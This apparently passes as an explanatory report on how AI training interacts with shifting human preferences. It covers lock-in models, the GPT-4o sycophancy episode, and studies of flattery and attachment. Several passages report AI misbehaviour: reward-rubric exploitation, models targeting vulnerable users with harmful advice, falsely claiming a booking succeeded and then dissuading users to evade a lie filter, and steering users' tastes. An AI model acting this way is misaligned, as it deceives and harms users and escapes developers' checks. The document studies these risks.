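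Rubrics that change during training have produced moderate gains so far. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), a policy trained with changing rubrics scored 2.0 points higher on average than one trained with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1, and 9.5 points higher than one trained with an ordinary reward model. *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that such rubrics are updated only after the policy has used a trick. Its method simulates likely tricks and repairs the rubric before training, much as AlphaStar's exploiters searched for weaknesses before human opponents could find them.

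*Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a single model writes guidance for itself and learns from it as a reward. The method outperformed standard GRPO training on simulated household, science and shopping tasks. These tasks have clear goals, so overly lenient self-assessments would show up as failed tasks. On tasks without such goals, a model that rewards itself would have an obvious opportunity to collude with itself.

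### Foresight about a person

The foresighted correction depends on the policy being unable to change raters' true preferences. If the policy can change the raters as well as the reward model, its score can rise either because its answers got better or because the raters became easier to please, and training with full foresight would reward both.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in content recommendation systems. A system can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by making them easier to predict. The benefit of changing users comes later, so it doesn't count toward a short-sighted learner's objective. Krueger and colleagues say the incentive to change users still exists but is hidden from such a learner.

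Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether a learner discovers that it can make its future targets easier to predict. The learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best immediate guess for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero next time. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes all the error on the first at the next step, so it lowers the total error whenever the first number's variance is above 0.25. Learners trained in the ordinary way kept guessing zero. When the researchers trained several learners at once and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the learners often switched to guessing above 0.5. Developers who keep whichever version of a chatbot brings back the most users could unintentionally create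 a similar incentive.

Economists and computer scientists who study prediction make the same distinction. *Performative Power* (2022) separates learning, in which a firm adapts to people as they are, from steering, in which it changes their behaviour to suit itself. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that machine learning research had traditionally studied only the first. Suppose a firm mispredicts 30 per cent of its customers' choices. A better model might cut this to 25 per cent, and encouraging more predictable habits might cut it to 15, but a firm that measures only its error rate would count both as progress.

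*MONA* (2025) gives nearly the opposite advice from Gauthier and colleagues. It trains a model only on the immediate result of each action, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. The model then gets no reward for long-term strategies that the overseer doesn't understand or approve of. This helps only if the overseer's judgment is sound, so it offers less protection when the overseer is the person whose preferences are changing.

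The two proposals are compatible in principle, because a policy could account for its effect on the reward model while treating people as fixed. The estimated correction makes this separation difficult in practice, because it gives a bonus to answers whose scores rose at the last retraining, on the assumption that the reward model had underrated them. But scores also rise if people have come to like such answers more. If users grow fond of flattery and its score goes from 2 to 2.6, the correction would reward flattery even more than the new score does. Developers would need fresh judgments of the same answers from people who had not been using the chatbot to tell the two explanations apart.

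## Retraining on users' choices while their tastes shift

Keeping a reward model accurate is hard even when people's preferences stay the same. Wei and colleagues study the case where preferences change. In their model, users pick the outputs they like, a developer retrains the AI on those picks, and the users' tastes then drift towards whatever the new version shows them.

### The two update rules

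Suppose a model can produce a fixed set of items, such as styles of prose or kinds of picture. The first rule gives each item's share of the output after another round of training:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \eta\,H_t(x)\,p_t(x) + (1-\eta)\,q(x)$$

Here *p*ₜ(*x*) is item *x*'s current share, *q*(*x*) is its share of the reference data, and η is the fraction of the training data that comes from users' picks. *H*ₜ(*x*) is the factor by which users' picks change the item's share, and is above 1 for items they favour. Users see several outputs and pick each with probability proportional to e^(τ*r*), where *r* measures how well the output matches their tastes and τ sets how strongly *r* affects their choice. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores of τ*r*.

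The second rule moves the tastes:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

The tastes, *w*ₜ, are a list of weights on features such as tone or topic. The barred term is the average of those features in the new model's output, and β sets how far tastes move towards that average each round.

For a small example, suppose a chatbot writes in either a plain or an ornate style, users compare two outputs at a time, and there is no reference data. Let *p* be the ornate share of the output, *a* the users' taste for ornate prose, and 1 − *a* their taste for plain prose. The two rules become:

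$$p' = p^2 + \frac{2p(1-p)}{1+e^{-\tau(2a-1)}}, \qquad a' = (1-\beta)\,a + \beta\,p'$$

Let τ be 5 and β be 0.5, and let the chatbot start out 60 per cent ornate. The first group of users has a taste for ornate prose of 45 per cent. In 36 per cent of comparisons, they see two ornate outputs and have to pick one. In another 48 per cent, they see one of each and pick the ornate one 38 per cent of the time. The next version is therefore 54 per cent ornate, and the users' taste moves halfway towards that, to about 50 per cent. A second group starts with a taste of 40 per cent:

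| Round | Ornate share, first group | Taste for ornate, first group | Ornate share, second group | Taste for ornate, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 54% | 50% | 49% | 44% |
| 2 | 54% | 52% | 42% | 43% |
| 4 | 60% | 57% | 23% | 31% |
| 6 | 80% | 71% | 2% | 11% |
| 8 | 99% | 90% | 0% | 3% |

Both groups preferred plain prose at the start, but the first group's chatbot ended up writing almost entirely ornate prose, and the group came to like it. If tastes moved only a fifth of the way each round, the first group would get plain prose too. Users end up with more of what they already liked when their tastes drift slowly, but with the model's original style when their tastes drift fast.

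### End states with and without reference data

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any item can end up as the only one the model produces, with users' tastes matching it exactly. A mixture can't last if users like some of its items better than others, because their choices keep increasing the favourites' share. Items with identical features can coexist, since users have no reason to prefer one. Lock-in therefore applies to a style or topic more than to a particular sentence or picture.

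The proof that an item takes over applies only when the item is already close to doing so. With two unrelated styles, one must already have at least 87.5 per cent of the output and about 82 per cent of the users' taste. In the example above, the takeover starts from much further away.

Enough reference data changes the result completely. The system then has a single stable state, which it reaches from any starting point. Wei and colleagues guarantee this when:

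$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}$$

The two constants limit how much a small change in the output (*L*_p) or in tastes (*L*_w) can affect the next round of picks. When τ is 1, *L*_p is about 139 and *L*_w is about 109, so η has to be below 1/357, and reference data has to make up more than 99.7 per cent of the training data.

This is a worst-case bound, and the real requirement can be far lower. Suppose the reference data in the two-style example is half plain and half ornate. An even mixture is then the only end state, and a stable one, whenever reference data makes up more than τ/(4 + τ) of the training data:

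| Sharpness of choice, τ | Reference data for the guarantee | Reference data for the two-style example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 20% |
| 5 | All but about one training example in ten billion | 56% |

### The image experiment

Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with a real image generator and simulated users. In each round, the generator produced 10,000 small pictures from ten classes, a formula with τ at 5 picked 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on those 5,000. When the simulated users started out wanting only airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they started out wanting cats, cats came to dominate.

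With 90 per cent reference data, drawn evenly from the ten classes, both runs stayed close to an even split. With 50 per cent, airplanes levelled off at about half the output, so the loop was stable with far less reference data than the guarantee requires.

The experiment is less informative about shifting tastes than the theory is, because β was only 0.01, which let tastes move at most 18 per cent of the way towards the model's output over 20 rounds. The simulated users wanted airplanes from start to finish, so fixed tastes would probably have produced much the same result. Raising β to 0.3 slowed the airplanes' takeover, because early versions of the model still showed all ten classes, which weakened the users' taste for airplanes.

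The narrowing itself looks robust. The output of a second image generator reached 58 to 59 per cent airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. The output of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, went from a mixture of news topics to more than 90 per cent sports.

### Choosing the reference data

Reference data costs money, and some kinds cost more than others. Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest mix that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 per cent of the output or more, even if users never picked them. If reference data makes up a third of the training data, each of these classes needs about 24 per cent of it, because a third of 24 is 8. They compared this design with reference data spread evenly over all ten classes:

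| Reference data | Share of training data | Cost per round | Smallest share among the four classes after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix cost about two-thirds as much as the even mix that also met the target. Somebody still has to decide what deserves protection, which is harder for opinions and writing styles than for frogs.

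Text from outside the loop is also getting harder to find. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that, by late 2024, up to 22 per cent of computer science papers showed signs of changes made by language models. A developer who used such papers as reference data would feed earlier models' habits back into training.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Beliefs, including false ones, can lock in just as tastes can. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people and one AI, all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person gathers noisy evidence and reports an overall belief to the AI. The AI pools the reports and announces the result, which people treat as independent evidence. But the result is based partly on their own reports, so they count their own evidence twice, report their inflated confidence to the AI, and count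 the same evidence again.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, and *N* − 1 the number of people. Each trip round the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the group locks in to a false belief when:

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

If the product is 0.8, a piece of evidence gets at most five times its proper weight (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...), and new evidence can still correct mistakes. If it is 1.5, the first observations return with 58 times their original weight after ten trips. New evidence never outweighs them, and the group grows increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

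With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. Lock-in still isn't inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The paper doesn't estimate either weight for a real chatbot, so the threshold explains how lock-in could happen but not how likely it is.

They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an authority that read and summarised all the opinions, and the 100 then revised their own. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In one run, they started out balanced around 0.5 and ended near 0.9. Simple averaging would have kept them near 0.5, so the shift probably reflects how this model summarises and revises opinions.

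People may not revise their opinions the way simulated users do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in Britain read Reddit comments and update their views, then asked six language models to simulate each person. None of the models reproduced people's initial views, or updated faithfully from the initial views it had generated. Pohl and colleagues conclude that such simulations are unreliable unless they start from realistic views. Qiu and colleagues started from real posts, but the model generated every opinion after the first round.

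### A test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of lock-in in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They used a language model to extract ideas from the conversations, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and focused on the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is low when two randomly chosen ideas tend to come from the same small branch.

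If the hypothesis is right, the diversity of people's messages should fall over time, and it should fall faster after each switch to a new version of the model, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. The test of the second prediction is whether the decline steepens on the date of the switch. This assumes that most other influences change smoothly.

The results were mixed. On moral, political and religious ideas, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the trend bent downwards at all three version changes. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures of diversity pointed downwards after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

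Even a clear bend would have more than one explanation. A new version differs from the old one in many ways other than the age of its training data, and people may ask it different things because it is better at some tasks or refuses others. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as early-stage and suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

### Tastes that move away from the model

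Wei and colleagues also discuss versions in which the pull on people's tastes levels off or depends on how similar the output already is to those tastes. In all of these versions, tastes still move towards the output, so they can't cycle, because cycling requires tastes to move away from the output.

A model by three Google DeepMind researchers makes it easy to see what happens if they do. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a user and a personal assistant that adapt to each other. Without social influence and random changes, their rules are:

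$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + k(E - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t)$$

*V* is what the user values, *M* is the assistant's estimate of *V*, and *E* is what would suit the user's circumstances. The assistant pulls *V* with strength α, the user's circumstances pull it with strength *k*, and the assistant updates *M* at rate λ.

Tomašev and colleagues use the model to study a different kind of lock-in, in which an assistant holds people to their own past values. If circumstances change at a steady pace, the user lags behind them by (α + λ)/(λ*k*) rounds. With the paper's standard settings, the lag is 40 rounds, compared with 20 for someone without an assistant. Reference data that never changed might also tie people to their past values, so developers who rely on it would need to keep updating it.

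As long as the steps are small, *V* and *M* move in waves only if:

$$(\alpha + k - \lambda)^2 + 4\alpha\lambda < 0$$

When α is positive, the left side is positive and there are no waves. When α is negative, meaning that people move away from what the assistant gives them, the condition can hold. Suppose *V* and *M* measure how ornate people want their prose and how ornate the chatbot makes it, with 0 as the level people would like if they had never used a chatbot. Let *k* and λ both be 0.2, and start with a chatbot that is far too ornate:

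| Round | Taste, α = 0.36 | Chatbot, α = 0.36 | Taste, α = −0.36 | Chatbot, α = −0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | −18 | −9 |
| 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −9 |
| 24 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 9 |

With attraction, both settle back towards 0. With aversion, people turn against the ornate prose and want very plain prose, the chatbot follows, and they then tire of plain prose. The cycle repeats about every 31 rounds.

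The swings persist, however, only if people's dislike of the chatbot's style outweighs the pull of their ordinary tastes, as it does here (0.36 against 0.2). With a weaker aversion of −0.1, the swings shrink by 14 per cent each round and disappear before completing a cycle.

### Signs of aversion in academic writing

The best evidence that people do move away comes from the word "delve". ChatGPT used it far more often than people did, and it spread through scientific abstracts in 2023. In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words typical of ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve", "intricate" and several others became less common almost immediately afterwards, while "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept spreading.

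Geng and Trotta think authors dropped the words because the words had acquired a bad reputation. Another group attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the decline would then have started later. Their explanation also fits the differences between words, since "significant" is too common to reveal that an author used an LLM. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) similarly suggests that "underscore" is so common in the full texts of papers because it sounds academic enough for authors to leave in, whereas they are more likely to replace "delve" or "showcase".

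Patterns of phrasing, as well as single words, plainly annoy some readers. A 2026 paper on the spread of antithesis, the pairing of contrasting phrases, is titled *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. (NLP is the study of language by computer.)

This is aversion, but so far only half a cycle. To complete the cycle, models would have to give up the disliked style, people would have to tire of its replacement, and the old style would have to come back. People may also avoid a word without disliking it. An author who deletes "delve" to hide the use of ChatGPT might still vote for an answer that contains it. Fashions in clothes and names do come back, so a full cycle is conceivable, but it might take decades.

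### Whether writing is becoming more alike

If attraction is the stronger force, people's writing should become more uniform, and controlled experiments find that it does. Kosch and colleagues describe two of them. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model produced less varied work as a group. In the other, ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. A study of 880,000 texts likewise found that AI makes writing more uniform without changing the main content.

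Kosch and colleagues' own results point the other way. They analysed all 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. The prose became denser and harder to read, but the vocabulary grew more varied. Papers shared more phrases with each other from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but this overlap had returned to its historical level by 2026. One conference can't settle the matter, and its authors probably know more about chatbots than most people do. Still, the experiments lasted one session each, whereas these authors had years to adapt to the tools, edit their output and react against them.

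All this evidence comes from people's writing, which may reveal little about what they like, since much of the change comes from pasting in a model's words. Speech is better evidence. Kosch and colleagues cite research estimating that, after ChatGPT's release, the words it uses especially often became more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts than they would have been without it. People seem to have absorbed these words, but using a word more often doesn't necessarily mean they prefer prose that contains it.

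How much variety survives may depend on how the feedback is organised. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model and finds that long-run variety is lowest when everyone learns from one shared AI model that also learns from them, and highest when each writer has a personalised model. Separate branches preserved variety on Picbreeder in much the same way. People can also supply variety themselves, somewhat as reference data does. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised each other's stories, while groups that included people kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

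### How fast people change

The two-style example shows why the speed of change matters. If tastes move slowly, the model converges on what people originally liked, which reduces variety but doesn't override their preferences. At the β of 0.01 used in the image experiment, tastes would take 69 rounds to move halfway towards a fixed output, or more than eleven years if developers retrained every two months. But Wei and colleagues chose that β for a simulation, and real tastes could change faster or slower.

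Political opinions are the best-studied case, and the effect on them depends on how a chatbot tries to change them. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) summarises *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study of nearly 20,000 conversations in which AI models shifted people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

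A field experiment supports him. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 points. If the quiet effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would take more than a year and a half to match that one conversation.

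This is good evidence that everyday use doesn't rapidly change people's minds about politics, but weaker evidence about the loops that Wei and Qiu describe. The chatbot argued against what people believed, while a model trained on their choices would mostly agree with them, and people may resist agreement less than argument. Tastes may also be easier to change than opinions, because someone with a firm view on taxes has reasons to defend it, while few people have reasons to defend the paragraph length they prefer.

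## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and attachment to chatbots

Weeks of ordinary chatbot use may hardly change people's political opinions, but how much they want a chatbot's company may be easier to change. The best-known case is GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2025. In April, OpenAI released a version that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August, users protested until the company brought it back.

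### How the update went wrong

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, alongside other changes that included better use of memory and fresher data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check.

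Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores higher after any one or two changes, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

The checks before launch gave mixed results:

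| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the experts' unease and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

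OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's personality could now block a launch, even if users liked the model in trials.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish how heavily it weighted each reward signal or the results of retraining without the thumbs ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

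### Protest, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after strong protests. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to newer models. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o. The model was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI had already withdrawn the April version, so these users missed a different version of the model.

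OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates its appeal, because most users couldn't choose it without paying. OpenAI said improvements to its newer models had made the retirement possible. Tech Digest's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o and other older ChatGPT models in February 2026* (2026) lists more control over the chatbot's personality among the newer models' features.

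Some users tried to build their own replacements before the deadline, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reported that the campaign to save the model was still active in October. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the trained model without its training data or methods. Other companies' software can still use GPT-4o, but *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

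Chatbot users in China had a similar loss on 15 July 2026, when at least two large platforms removed the characters they had created. Rules that took effect the same day forbid human-like chatbots from pleasing users excessively or inducing emotional dependence. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover vanished this summer"), 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten people who had lost an AI partner this way. Some had saved years of conversations, hoping to recreate the partner elsewhere, while others thought that a copy would not be the same and said goodbye.

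### Collusion or mis-measurement

The thumbs ratings created the same incentive that Sklar and colleagues feared would lead pupils and software tutors into a silent pact. But the April incident looks more like mismeasurement than such a pact. The flattering version was available for only a few days, which left little time for tastes to adapt, and many users disliked it. Users' quick reactions to single answers had poorly predicted how they would feel about constant flattery.

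OpenAI could correct the mistake because it had information besides the ratings, including complaints and its own staff's impressions. The flattery was also crude enough for people to notice. A milder version might have earned the same approval in the trial and stayed in use for months.

The events of August come closer to collusion. Subscribers wanted a model that pleased them, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep it available. But an arrangement that both sides like is collusion only if it leaves them worse off, and GPT-4o's supporters say it helped them. The protests also don't show that GPT-4o changed anyone's tastes, since the people who missed it may have preferred a warm chatbot from the start. Finding out whether it changed their tastes or suited tastes they already had requires experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots.

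### How training amplifies agreement

Flattery can grow during training even if nobody's tastes change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let *p* be the chance that the starting model agrees with the belief instead of correcting it. After idealised preference training, that chance changes by:

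$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

*m*₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree with the user, *m*₀ is the average over those that correct them, and *Z* is the average over all answers. As before, *r* is an answer's reward and β is the strength of training. Agreement becomes more common whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 90 per cent of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10 per cent, which are especially charming, score 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3. If the starting model agrees 30 per cent of the time, training has these effects:

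| Strength of training, β | Chance of agreeing with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 26% |
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 71% |

Gentle training makes this model more honest, but stronger training on the same rewards makes it sycophantic. The result also depends on the starting point, since a model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first would reach just 5 per cent when β is 2.

The bias in the rewards comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Whether weak training increases or reduces agreement depends on the average logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, rather than on its overall share of the votes. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the votes in nine out of ten comparisons but only 1 per cent in the tenth, where the user's false belief is dangerous. It wins 54 per cent of the votes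 overall, but the average is slightly negative (−0.09), so weak training would reduce agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. For each of a set of factual questions, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest. Since correcting answers scored higher on most questions, preference training does not inevitably produce sycophancy.

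They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because that person is likely to share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, thumbs ratings would be riskier than ratings from paid raters who judge answers to other people's prompts.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is:

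$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

The penalty of 0.86 in the last row of the table brings agreement back to 30 per cent, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model had before training. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under strong training could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### Why people reward flattery, and what it does to them

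People prefer chatbots that take their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 AI models do this. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had judged that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

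They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a story about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and saw either a flattering or a more critical answer from an AI. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a more critical chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery on scales from 1 to 7:

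| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.64 | +0.46 |

Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. So a developer who trained on their ratings would make the chatbot more flattering, which would do some harm to users' relationships. The flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the harm. But the experiments compared it with a critical chatbot rather than with no chatbot, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. They also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether people later apologised.

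A model can also learn to flatter only the people who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At that rate, a developer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with such users.

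Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. When another AI model filtered such lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Because an AI model played all the users, the study shows what this kind of training can produce but not how many real people would reward the behaviour.

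### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The best evidence on whether a chatbot changes what people want comes from a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how strongly a chatbot based on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B tried to form a relationship with its user. They first found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with friendliness, personal disclosure and claims to have feelings. They then added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to create five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm).

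The trial randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions. Each participant talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

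The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on scales from 0 to 100:

| What participants reported | Difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warm versions |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warm versions |
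| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |

Participants tired of the warm chatbots and slowly came to like the cold ones. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the two would have been equally engaging after about 11 more sessions. But people who had used a warm chatbot became more attached to it and wanted more AI companionship at the end. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also find in addiction.

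Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health or on loneliness and social connection. It improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than the group that had only one conversation, so their daily talks may have wasted time rather than caused harm.

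Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5, while the largest dose, +1, put some people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about +0.28, closer to the peak than to the cold end of the scale.

For 23 per cent of individual participants, wanting rose while liking fell. This pattern was more common with warm chatbots, with one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11.

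Preferences changed with exposure, and random assignment makes the chatbot's warmth the likely cause. A single conversation had no clear effect on the wish for companionship a month later. The 5.8-point shift is modest, however, and is based on what people said they would do. The evidence on attachment is also less clear than the averages suggest, because most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. They might have been reacting to the end of the study rather than developing a steadily growing need.

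The result complicates the model by Wei and colleagues, in which a single set of tastes drifts towards whatever the AI produces. Here, people's enjoyment of warmth declined while their desire for more of the chatbot's company grew. Retraining on ratings given after each conversation might therefore gradually make the chatbot cooler, while retraining on how often people came back could make it warmer, and those users would then want still more of its company. Ratings from a first conversation would also favour warmth, since its advantage is largest then.

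### Earlier selves and later selves

If a chatbot changes what people want, developers have to decide whether to satisfy the old preferences or the new ones. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction doesn't settle this, because the chatbot may have helped shape what users later find satisfying.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an AI that takes actions, moves between situations and collects rewards. The extended version, called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, and the same action can earn different rewards depending on θ.

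In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The original Bob rates this at −100 each time. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates it at +100, but he changes back if the AI stops. If doing nothing scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories ten times in a row earns:

| Whose verdict counts | Total for ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The original Bob | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | +800 |
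| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |

Always following the original self's preferences isn't safe either. If Bob is already a believer when the developer learns his preferences, the AI will keep him one. The developer can't fix this by asking him again later, because he will say he wants to stay as he is. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

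Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules, and each has a serious flaw:

| Rule: judge the AI by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
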